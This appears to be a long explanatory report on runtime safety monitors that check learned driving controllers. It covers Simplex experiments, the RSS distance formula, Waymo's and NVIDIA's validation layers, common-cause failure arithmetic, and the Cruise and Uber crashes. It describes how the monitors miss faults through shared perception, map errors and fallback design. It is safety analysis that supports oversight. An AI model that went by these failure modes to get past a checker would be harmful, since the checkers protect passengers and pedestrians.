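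Their first experiment used an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. The control software ran in 4 ms steps, and the slowest exchange between the two machines, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 ms. This left only 0.02 ms to spare, even though the network had just 769 parameters.

The second was a small rover in a corridor. The monitor used lidar distances straight ahead and 45 degrees to each side. As an obstacle came closer, the rover had to stay below 1.5 m/s, then below 1 m/s, and finally stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100 ms cycle. When the researchers simulated an attack that doubled the speed the network requested, the monitor reduced the speed near the walls and the rover finished the course.

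Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and give no collision rates, so these experiments show that the design can work but not how often it fails. The network's steering and the monitor both relied on the same three lidar distances, so a lidar error could cause both to fail (a common-cause failure).

### When safe driving is not enough

A car can avoid every collision and still fail to complete its trip, for example by missing a required turn or entering a closed area. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor that checks for both kinds of failure. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road, enter a restricted area, or no longer be able to reach its checkpoints and destination with its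 remaining fuel. As a fallback, the car slows down and stays in its lane.

The researchers tested it in a highway simulator by deliberately corrupting the planner's commands. Each method drove the same 108 trips.

| Method | Completed trips | Trips with a restricted-area violation |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex, collision risk only | 44% | 31% |
| Check of the trip's current state | 44% | 29% |
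| Prediction of collisions and trip progress | 73% | 15% |

The version of Simplex that checked only collision risk did not help because most of the corrupted commands were not immediately dangerous. The monitor that checked the trip's current state detected 41% of the faults but did not increase the number of completed trips, because its alarms often came too late. A small test with a learned controller, using 36 trips for each method, had similar results. The controller completed 28% of its trips without the new monitor and 75% with it.

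The remaining failures are more relevant to safety. The researchers analysed 30 failed trips. The fallback had started in all of them but was not enough, and in 24 the car violated a driving-safety limit. Twenty-one involved dense traffic, where slowing down and staying in the lane may not leave enough room. Detection was late or absent in only nine. A better fallback would probably help more than a better monitor here, though the results come from one simulator and three sets of random conditions.

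### The safe following distance in RSS

A prediction that other cars keep their current speed fails when the car in front brakes hard. RSS avoids this by assuming the worst behaviour that a driver should reasonably expect. For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = max(0, vr·t + a·t²/2 + (vr + a·t)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax))

The symbols mean:

- d is the smallest safe distance between the cars, in metres.
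- vr is the speed of the rear car, and vf is the speed of the front car.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the highest acceleration the rear car might have during the response time.
- bmin is the least braking that the rear car is certain to apply after the response time.
- bmax is the hardest braking that the front car might apply.

The formula compares the places where the two cars would stop. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². The front car stops after 20²/16 = 25 m. During its response time, the rear car travels 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, or about 65.4 m in total. The difference is

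d = 65.4 − 25 = 40.4 m

The maximum with zero prevents a negative result when the front car is much faster.

If the actual distance falls below d, RSS allows the rear car to accelerate by at most a during the response time, then requires it to brake by at least bmin until the distance is safe again. In a Simplex system, the formula can serve as the switching rule and this braking as the safe controller. The check takes only a few multiplications, far less computation than calculating reachable sets.

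RSS has similar rules for the distance to cars alongside, and it also covers right of way and places with a blocked view. The "responsibility" in its name refers to who causes a crash. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, none would cause a crash. But a driver who ignores the rules can still hit a car that follows them.

### When the perception system is wrong

Suppose the perception system reports a distance of 45 m when the real distance is 35 m. The monitor compares 45 m with the required 40.4 m and allows the rear car to continue, although it is 5.4 m too close. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds exactly as RSS requires, the rear car hits it at about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). The collision happens because the monitor received the wrong distance, even though the formula and the arithmetic are correct.

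An error in speed can be just as serious. If the system reports that the front car is travelling at 20 m/s when it is only doing 15 m/s, the required distance is 51.3 m, but the monitor would still accept 41 m.

RSS does not check the distance to a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. The earlier emergency-braking monitor had the same limitation because it took its object list from the camera network. RSS's rule about blocked views requires the car to allow for a person who might step out from behind a parked van, but it does not help when the perception system misses someone standing in plain view.

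Simplex has the same weakness. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer around learned controllers, but acknowledge that sensor noise and perception errors pass into the model of the surroundings that such checks use. They propose that a perception component report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when conditions exceed its limits. This would not help with errors the network makes confidently.

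A monitor with its own radar would not rely on the camera network's distance estimate. The commercial trajectory checks from Waymo and NVIDIA also depend on where their obstacle data comes from.

### The cost of cautious assumptions

The result of the RSS formula depends heavily on the values that engineers choose. For two cars at 20 m/s, changing one value at a time gives:

| Assumption | Required distance |
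|---|---|
| Values from the earlier example | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Rear car certain to brake at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Rear car certain to brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |

The last row assumes that the rear car can always brake as hard as the front car. This may be true on a dry road with good tyres, but relying on it in the rain could cause a crash. The first row is safer, but it keeps the car two seconds behind the one in front, and other drivers will often move into a gap that large.

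If another car moves in 25 m ahead at the same speed, the distance is too short. Under the original values, the rear car has to slow to about 17 m/s before 25 m is enough, which takes about 0.7 s of braking at 4 m/s². Most human drivers would only ease off the accelerator, and a driver close behind may not expect the car to brake. A designer could allow gentler braking in such cases, but the car would then spend longer without enough room for an emergency stop.

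Allowing for sensor errors has a similar drawback. If the sensor may overstate distances by up to 10 m, the monitor can subtract 10 m from every reading. It would then correctly reject the reading of 45 m. But it would also brake when the sensor correctly reads 48 m, because the car would need a reading above 50.4 m to avoid an intervention.

Musau and colleagues measured this effect in more than 6,000 one-minute simulations. They widened the ranges for the car's acceleration and motor response and recorded how much of the time the neural network was in control.

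| Uncertainty in the vehicle model | Network in control, exact position known | Network in control, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

At 45% uncertainty with an estimated position, the safe controller was in control nearly all the time. The area of the predicted boxes had grown from about 10 to more than 2,400 in the study's units, so they almost always overlapped something. Uncertainty about the other cars' positions and speeds had less effect, because it mattered only when those cars were close.

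Tsai and Hariri also measured how often their monitor rejected good commands in trips without faults. The rate was 1% when the monitor predicted one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. The drop at eight steps is hard to explain. The completion rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, so each figure may come from only six trips.

The best way to reduce needless interventions is to make the assumptions more accurate. A car that can measure how slippery the road is does not have to assume rain on a dry day. But safety then also depends on that measurement, and if the car measures a wet road as dry, the monitor will switch too late.

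### Returning control to the learned controller

After an intervention, the monitor must decide when the learned controller may drive again. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay with the safe controller until a specified condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe set.

An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly. Suppose a car brakes because it is 40 m behind another car and needs 40.4 m. Once it has dropped back a little, the learned controller takes over, accelerates and triggers the brakes again. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and the driver behind could not predict what the car would do. Rapid switching can also make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable when used alone.

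The experiments described above used four different conditions for returning control:

| System | When the learned controller may take over again |
|---|---|
| Racing car | After the monitor has accepted its commands for 30 control periods (1.5 s) |
| Pendulum | When an instability score falls below 0.1, after switching away at 1 |
| Delivery robot | After at least 12.45 s, if the next predicted state is safe |
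| Rover, after a full stop | When a person acknowledges the stop |

The racing car's condition has the advantage of testing the learned controller before it regains control. But the safe controller drives slowly during the test, so a command that would be dangerous at full speed may pass. The wide gap between the pendulum's two thresholds prevents rapid switching and gives the safe controller time to bring the rod close to upright.

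Jäger and colleagues set the robot's waiting time to the longest time the safe controller took to get back to the path in their simulations. This cautious choice helps explain why the robot lost its speed advantage on the square track, where every corner could start another wait. They suggest allowing some earlier returns as long as the average wait stays long enough, but this would need stricter monitoring.

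Requiring a person to acknowledge the stop is reasonable for a rover in a laboratory corridor, but in a driverless car it could leave passengers in a live traffic lane until someone at a remote centre responds.

None of these conditions shows that the original problem has gone away. Suppose a learned controller does not recognise a stopped lorry ahead, and a radar-based monitor brakes the car. The car is now stopped safely behind the lorry, so the monitor may return control. The learned controller then accelerates towards the lorry, and the monitor brakes again. Simplex prevents a collision each time if its assumptions hold, but the car makes no progress. A carmaker could keep the safe controller in charge after several interventions in a row. That controller would have to do more than brake, because the car still has to get out of the lane.

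## Waymo and NVIDIA: a second system checking an AI driver

The Simplex experiments used small robots and simulators, but Waymo and NVIDIA have put a similar arrangement on public roads. A large learned model plans the car's motion, and a second system checks the plan. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis. NVIDIA makes chips and sells driving software to carmakers, including software for a driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Both companies describe their checks mainly in blog posts, interviews and product pages, which give far less detail than the research papers on Simplex.

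### How a trajectory reaches Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the system that drives its cars. A trajectory passes through four parts:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and also embeddings, which are strings of numbers that describe the scene in a form the model learned during training.
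2. A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, interprets unusual scenes from camera data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.
3. A "world decoder" uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map and generate trajectories for the car. It also outputs "signals for trajectory validation".
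4. A separate validation layer in the car verifies the trajectories.

The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

The validation layer therefore receives trajectories, and probably the object list and the map. Waymo writes that compact descriptions such as objects and road elements allow safety validation while the car is driving. It has not published a list of the layer's inputs or stated whether the layer also processes raw sensor data.

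### What the layer checks

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. If a path violates a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not name the limits.

These checks need very different amounts of information. Taking a bend with a radius of 20 m at 15 m/s requires a lateral acceleration of 15²/20, or about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The layer could reject such a trajectory without any information about the surroundings. It needs the colour of the light to reject a turn through a red light. Rejecting a collision course requires the position and likely movement of everyone nearby, which normally come from learned perception.

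Like Simplex, these checks don't need a list of the ways the driving model could fail. But someone has to choose the physical limits, and the layer has to apply traffic laws to situations lawmakers may not have considered.

Waymo has not disclosed what happens after the layer rejects a trajectory. The term "hard backstop" suggests that the car does not follow it, but the car then needs another plan, and there is no driver to take over. The layer could ask the model for another trajectory, which would take time. It could also keep an earlier trajectory that ends in a stop, as in some Simplex designs, or simply brake. Braking can cause problems too, as when Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a San Francisco power cut in 2025.

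### What independence can mean for a learned checker

Waymo calls the layer independent and "AI-based". It mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". Checking a car's speed against the limit does not require learning, so the learned part may judge collision risk or interpret traffic laws, but Waymo does not explain what that part does.

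Checking software can be independent of the driving model in several ways. It can run in its own memory or on its own chip, so that it keeps running if the driving model crashes. A different team can build it with different training data. It can also have its own sensors, or at least process the sensor data separately. Waymo's word "separate" supports some form of the first kind of independence, but the company has published nothing to support the other two.

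The December account gives some reason for doubt, because the world decoder generates both the trajectory and signals for validating it. If the encoder misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the decoder may plan a path through them and also signal that the path is clear. The layer can avoid this error only if it has another source of information. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which could show that something solid is there, so the company has the hardware for a more independent check.

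Two patent documents describe stricter kinds of independence, though a patent is not evidence that any car uses the design. Danford (2022), in *Independent trajectory validation system for vehicles*, has the planner use one sensor, which leaves the validator free to use another. *Redundant Vehicle Trajectory Validation* describes two neural networks on two chips, each with its own set of camera inputs. Software draws the planned path onto a camera image, each network checks it, and the car follows the path only if both accept it. If each network independently rejected 1% of good paths, the car would reject about 2% of them. Low sun could still blind both sets of cameras.

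Waymo's testing may have a similar overlap. Its simulator and its "Critic", a model that looks for bad driving in recorded trips, come from the same foundation model as the driver. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But if all three models have trouble with the same unusual object, the simulator may not reproduce it realistically and the Critic may not flag the driver's mistake.

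### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

In NVIDIA's software for the CLA, an end-to-end model does the core driving, turning sensor data into a trajectory. A separate, complete chain of driving software, which NVIDIA calls a parallel classical safety stack, provides redundancy and "guardrails". The classical stack handles perception, prediction and planning as separate steps, according to VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*, a machine-written summary of an NVIDIA video.

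The CLA system is a level 2 product, although NVIDIA markets it as "Level 2++". It can steer through city streets from one address to another, but the driver remains responsible. The driver can also adjust the steering without switching the system off. It reached US customers in January 2026, according to 42HOW's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?*

In a video quoted in *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a reason for the second stack. He says of Alpamayo, the company's family of driving models, that "we don't know what it can't do". The second, classical stack is meant to protect against the model's failures without requiring a list of them.

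### Three accounts of who decides

NVIDIA has not published the rule that chooses between the stacks, and its executives have described it in different ways.

Sarah Tariq, who leads NVIDIA's driving software, described the car as choosing between paths. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the two stacks run in parallel and the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the one from the end-to-end model.

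Huang told an audience in January 2026 that if the system is not very confident, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to a simpler system, according to TechInformed (2026).

Ali Kani, the head of NVIDIA's automotive business, gave Ksenia Se an example of the classical stack blocking the end-to-end model when she rode with him in San Francisco. The end-to-end model might find a gap in traffic and start to turn right at a red light, but the classical stack blocks the turn if a sign forbids it.

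A real system could combine all three methods, but each has a weakness. Choosing between paths depends on how the evaluator scores safety and where it gets its obstacle data. Switching based on confidence does nothing when the model is wrong but its confidence is high. A veto works regardless of the model's confidence, but someone has to write the rule and the car has to read the sign.

The fallback is also hard to judge. If the classical stack can take over the driving, NVIDIA's design is close to Simplex, with the classical stack as the safe controller. If it can only block a turn, the car still needs another plan. In the CLA, the driver is there to handle either case.

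Tests of the published Alpamayo models would not settle how well this works. According to NVIDIA, developers use them as "teacher" models to derive smaller ones, rather than running them directly in cars. Se also cites NVIDIA's warning that Alpamayo is not a complete driving stack and lacks redundant safety mechanisms.

### The operating system underneath

Halos is NVIDIA's name for its whole safety programme, from chips to testing. In June 2026, NVIDIA described Halos OS, its software foundation for AI-driven vehicles, which has three layers in the car:

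- Halos Core is the operating system. Its hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions so that failures elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle controls. NVIDIA states that it complies with ISO 26262 at ASIL D.
- The Halos SDK connects the driving software to sensors and the rest of the vehicle. It includes a scheduler with predictable timing, a system for handling errors and a data recorder.
- Halos Applications contains rule-based safety functions, such as automatic emergency braking, and its own perception software.

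The hypervisor works like the one on the research rover. It protects the safety functions if the network crashes, but it does not stop a wrong trajectory that arrives intact.

NVIDIA told S&P Global that its driving software contains tens of thousands of monitors for errors and corruption, and compared some of them to the codes that detect flipped bits in memory. The monitors can make the car ignore a corrupted result.

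In the CLA, both stacks run on one Orin chip, according to RoboHorizon. A single hardware failure could therefore stop both, which is acceptable in a level 2 car if the driver takes over in time.

Huang has claimed that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" in the CLA is safety certified. The certificates NVIDIA lists are narrower, covering its cybersecurity process and the conformity of the DriveOS 6.0 operating system with ASIL D. NVIDIA also reports that its driving software passed a safety assessment under United Nations rules for complex electronics. Running on an ASIL D operating system does not make the neural network an ASIL D component. To rely on the classical stack through ASIL decomposition, engineers must also show that it is sufficiently independent of the network.

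### The driverless plans

NVIDIA presents the CLA as a step towards driverless cars, but those cars will have different hardware and no driver to fall back on. eeNews Europe reports that NVIDIA plans a level 4 version of the Mercedes-Benz S-Class, which will also run an end-to-end model in parallel with a classical stack. According to 42HOW, NVIDIA also plans to have robotaxis with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco by 2027.

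| | CLA (level 2) | Hyperion 10, the platform for level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer | One Orin chip | Two Thor chips |
| Cameras | 10 | 14, plus 4 inside the car |
| Radars | 5 | 9 |
| Lidar | None | 1 |
| Fallback | Driver | The system itself |

The second computer and the lidar remove two obvious ways for both stacks to fail together. The use of maps will also change. The CLA drives without high-definition maps, but NVIDIA's head of automotive, Xinzhou Wu, called the company's mapping team "very critical" for levels 3 and 4 in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026).

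Good results from the CLA would therefore be only weak evidence of how well the robotaxi would perform. At level 2, an attentive driver may correct an error that both stacks miss, without anyone recording it as a failure of the checker.

### When both systems fail together

The safety value of a second system depends mostly on how often it fails at the same moment as the first. Call each situation that the car has to handle correctly a demand. Suppose the driving model and the checker each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with a probability of

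1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a cause that makes both fail. If *p* is the failure probability of each system and β is the shared portion, the joint probability is

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The shared failures contribute 5 in a million, and the remaining failures coincide by chance about 9 times in a billion. The total is about 5 in a million, or 500 times the figure for independent systems.

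| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per 100 million demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 5% | 501 |
| 20% | 2,001 |

If the driving model and the checker failed independently, a fleet that meets a million demands a day would have one joint failure every 100 days. It would have five a day if 5% of the driving model's failures had a cause that also made the checker fail. The checker would still be useful, because it would catch about 95% of the driving model's failures, but that is less than the 99.99% calculated by assuming independence.

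Improving the checker may hardly help. If its separate failures became ten times rarer but the shared failures stayed the same, the figure in the 5% row would fall only from 501 to 500. Halving the shared failures would roughly halve that figure.

The 5% is illustrative, since neither company has published a figure, and the real share could easily be higher. If 30% of a driving model's dangerous errors were objects missing from its list, a checker using the same list would miss at least that 30%, however good its rules were. It could still catch other errors, such as a bad plan based on a correct list.

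### Where the overlap could be

Public descriptions allow a rough comparison of what the driving model and its checker might share.

| Possible common cause | Waymo | NVIDIA in the CLA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The driving model uses cameras, lidar and radar; the checker's sensors are undisclosed | Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors; the division between the stacks is undisclosed |
| Maps | A stored map, which Waymo treats as one input among several | Lane map built while driving, plus a navigation map |
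| Training data | Undisclosed for the checker | Human driving for the end-to-end model; undisclosed for classical perception |
| Computer | Undisclosed | One chip |
| Assumptions about braking and other drivers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Two programs that share a lidar sensor don't always fail together, because they can process its data differently and one may find a pedestrian that the other misses. But if dirt covers the sensor, neither program has the data it needs. Waymo's mix of sensors helps if the checker uses radar, which still works in heavy rain and fog that obscure the cameras.

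A map error can affect both systems even when every sensor works. If a road crew has reversed a lane and both systems use the old map, the model may plan to enter the lane and the checker may accept the plan as legal. Similarly, if hardly any training images show a person lying in the road, two networks may both classify such a person as debris.

Shared assumptions are harder to see because hand-written code may contain them too. If the planner and the checker both assume dry-road braking on a wet road, they will agree on a distance that is much too short, even if the checker is written as simple rules.

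### What the companies have not published

By early October 2026, neither company had published how often its checker intervenes, how many dangerous trajectories it accepts or how many good ones it rejects. Neither had published how long it takes to replace a bad trajectory with a corrected one, or a full list of the inputs that the checker shares with the AI driver.

Tariq's remark that the car usually takes the end-to-end model's path is the closest thing to an intervention rate, but "usually" could mean 60% or 99.99%. Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because a checker might rarely intervene either when the driving model is excellent or when the checker misses the same things as the model. The racing-car experiments showed that a controller can crash often even if the monitor accepts nearly all its commands.

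Se noticed some "ghost braking", or braking for no visible reason, during the ride in the CLA. A passenger cannot tell whether the classical stack raised a false alarm and intervened needlessly or the end-to-end model itself braked.

Waymo reports that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This is important evidence about the service as a whole, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributes. Over the same distance, a driving model that would cause 10 serious crashes without a checker gives the same total as one that would cause 100 but has a checker that prevents 90. The total also depends on the sensors, the roads Waymo chooses and the behaviour of other drivers.

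The CLA's top score from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-testing programme, has the same limitation. The rating covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but not how often the classical stack corrects the end-to-end model.

Waymo could measure the validation layer's effect by running the same scenes in its simulator with the layer on and off, then publishing the difference in collisions, needless stops and completed trips. The simulator would have to reproduce perception errors as well as traffic, because a checker that shares the driver's perception would look much better than it is if every object were listed correctly.

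A company would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to support the figure of 1 in 100 million with 95% confidence by testing alone. A rate of 5 in a million is easier to detect, because it would produce three joint failures in about 600,000 demands, on average. A company could therefore find out fairly early that its two systems are far from independent, as long as it can reliably recognise when both were wrong.

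### The case for a single end-to-end system

Tesla takes the opposite approach and relies exclusively on end-to-end neural networks, according to Hawkins. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says Tesla used to build separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". The article also reports that Wayve, a British developer, argues that one network can adapt more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Both companies expect simple architectures to win as data and computing power grow.

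NVIDIA accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges that dividing driving software into perception, prediction and planning can introduce inefficiencies and errors, because a planner that receives a short list of objects loses any information the list leaves out.

The argument can also apply to a checker. Suppose a delivery van is double-parked and the only way past it is to cross a solid line into an empty oncoming lane. Most human drivers would cross it carefully. A checker that enforced the line would leave the car stuck behind the van, so engineers would have to write an exception that defines how empty the lane must be and how long the car should wait. Those are the judgements that Elluswamy found hard to put into code. If the checker has poorer perception than the driving model, some of its interventions will replace a good plan with a worse one.

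Waymo replies that a single network is too hard to validate. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot undo the result by trying again. He says Waymo tested pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety bar. Waymo has not published those tests. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in standards that favour its long record of testing.

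The dispute is partly about terminology, because Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, meaning that errors in the final output adjust every part of the network. The disagreement that matters for supervision is whether something outside the network should be able to reject its trajectory. Elluswamy's argument is strong against hand-writing all of a car's driving behaviour, but a checker can have a much narrower task. If it only has to reject paths that hit someone, it does not need rules for when passing the van is polite.

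Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) had already proposed this division. They let a learned planner drive because more data can improve it, and added a simple rule-based layer because the planner offers no guarantee and sometimes behaves unpredictably.

No public comparison establishes whether a second system checking an AI driver makes it safer. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that in the company's own tests, drivers had to take over from its system about as often as from Tesla's. But NVIDIA did not release the data, the two cars differ in many ways besides the checker, and drivers may take over for reasons unrelated to danger.

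Wayve may rely less on a single network than its argument suggests. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's architecture diagram but could find no details about it. The sub-system could be a separate checker, or another part of the same network with the same blind spots.

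## Cruise, Uber and Waymo: supervision and fallback failures on public roads

Companies publish little about how often their checkers fail, but more usually becomes public after a serious incident. Three such incidents are documented well enough to distinguish an error in the driving software from an error in the monitor, the fallback or the human backup. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut.

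### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars and a human-driven Nissan crossed a junction side by side on a green light. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

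The times below come from the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with a California regulator, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials.

| Time from contact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 7.9 m/s |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 8.2 m/s |
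| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 8.5 m/s |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her | 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again | up to 3.4 m/s |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed fault triggers an immediate stop | |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 m further on | 0 |

The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Within a second of the collision, its classification and tracking became intermittent. It eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, without identifying what was there.

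Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed about another second to stop. Exponent adds that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's calculation that a braking request 0.78 s before contact would have been early enough, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. By those figures the car had time to brake, but nobody has shown that a monitor could have recognised the danger without also braking for many harmless events in neighbouring lanes.

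The worst failure came after the impact. Cruise's collision detection subsystem would register impacts, estimate their severity and select the car's response. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision that the subsystem rated as less severe, it would pull over to the outermost lane to get out of traffic.

The subsystem worked out where an impact had occurred from the tracked positions of objects just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying face down, and the lidars detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the subsystem placed her at the side of the car. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then began pulling over with her underneath it.

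The Cruise vehicle was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the vehicle's position as a permitted stopping place. According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was the software's misclassification of the impact as a side collision, and the map error was a contributing factor. In ISO 21448 terms, this looks like a multiple-point insufficiency, in which two weaknesses combine to cause harm.

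The software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because Cruise's engineers had designed the car to treat anything other than a vehicle as a person after a collision. The subsystem needed her position and had no second source for it. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

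An ordinary fault check that used no information about pedestrians ended the dragging four seconds after the car had moved off again. The pedestrian's body had made one rear wheel turn by a different amount from the other three, and the accumulated difference put the car into a "degraded state" that required an immediate stop.

Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating. Nobody was in the driver's seat, but Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, while another saw the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. The second movement lasted seven seconds, which left very little time for a remote operator to understand the video and intervene.

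### What the Cruise recall changed

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the defect was that after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should have stayed where it was. To remedy this, Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem. It told the regulator that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

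That is Cruise's own claim, and the recall report does not explain how the new version distinguishes the two cases or how often it now stops in traffic when it could safely have pulled over. The update addresses only the second movement, and Cruise did not claim that it would have prevented the first impact.

An earlier version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), includes an estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles at the time. If such events occur at random, the chance of seeing at least one in that distance is

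1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39% at the higher rate, and 1 − e^(−5/100) ≈ 5% at the lower one.

So Cruise could easily have driven that far without finding the flaw. Waymo's fleet has driven 200 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet with the same flaw would have between 2 and 20 such collisions on average.

The evidence has limits. A commentary by Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent also had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Cruise was a poor source at first, because its leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash but did not mention it in their first meetings with regulators. They relied instead on a video that internet problems kept some of the officials from seeing properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

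### Uber: 5.6 seconds of detection and no braking

On 18 March 2018 at 9:58 p.m., an Uber test car was driving itself at about 20 m/s (45 mph) along a lit road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and one employee in the driver's seat. It hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, at 17.4 m/s (39 mph), and she died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and had access to the recorded data.

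The system detected the woman 5.6 s before the crash, when she was more than 100 m away, and tracked her until impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian.

These changes of class did more harm than a single wrong label would have, because the software discarded an object's past positions each time its class changed. It used those positions, together with a typical goal for the class, to predict where the object was going. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

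Suppose someone walks across the road at 1.4 m/s. Two positions recorded half a second apart show that the person has moved 0.7 m towards the car's lane, and the software can use them to calculate when the person will reach it. If the software discards the first position because the label has changed from "vehicle" to "other", it treats the person as a stationary object beside the lane. A few label changes can prolong this error for seconds.

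### One second of waiting

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that needed deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

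After that second, the car would brake within the two limits if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would only slow down gradually and sound an alert, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The system determined 1.2 s before impact that a collision was imminent. According to *Blind Spot*, a secondary account of the crash, the car was then travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s). It was therefore about 21 m from the woman, and it covered nearly 18 m of that distance during the one-second delay.

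By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 17.9 m/s needs about 35 m to stop under Uber's limits, because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². Tempe police estimated that this car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road, which would stop it in 18 m, not counting the delay in the brakes. If the car had started to brake at once but within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her, at about 14 m/s instead of 17.4 m/s. It is unknown whether she would have survived at that speed.

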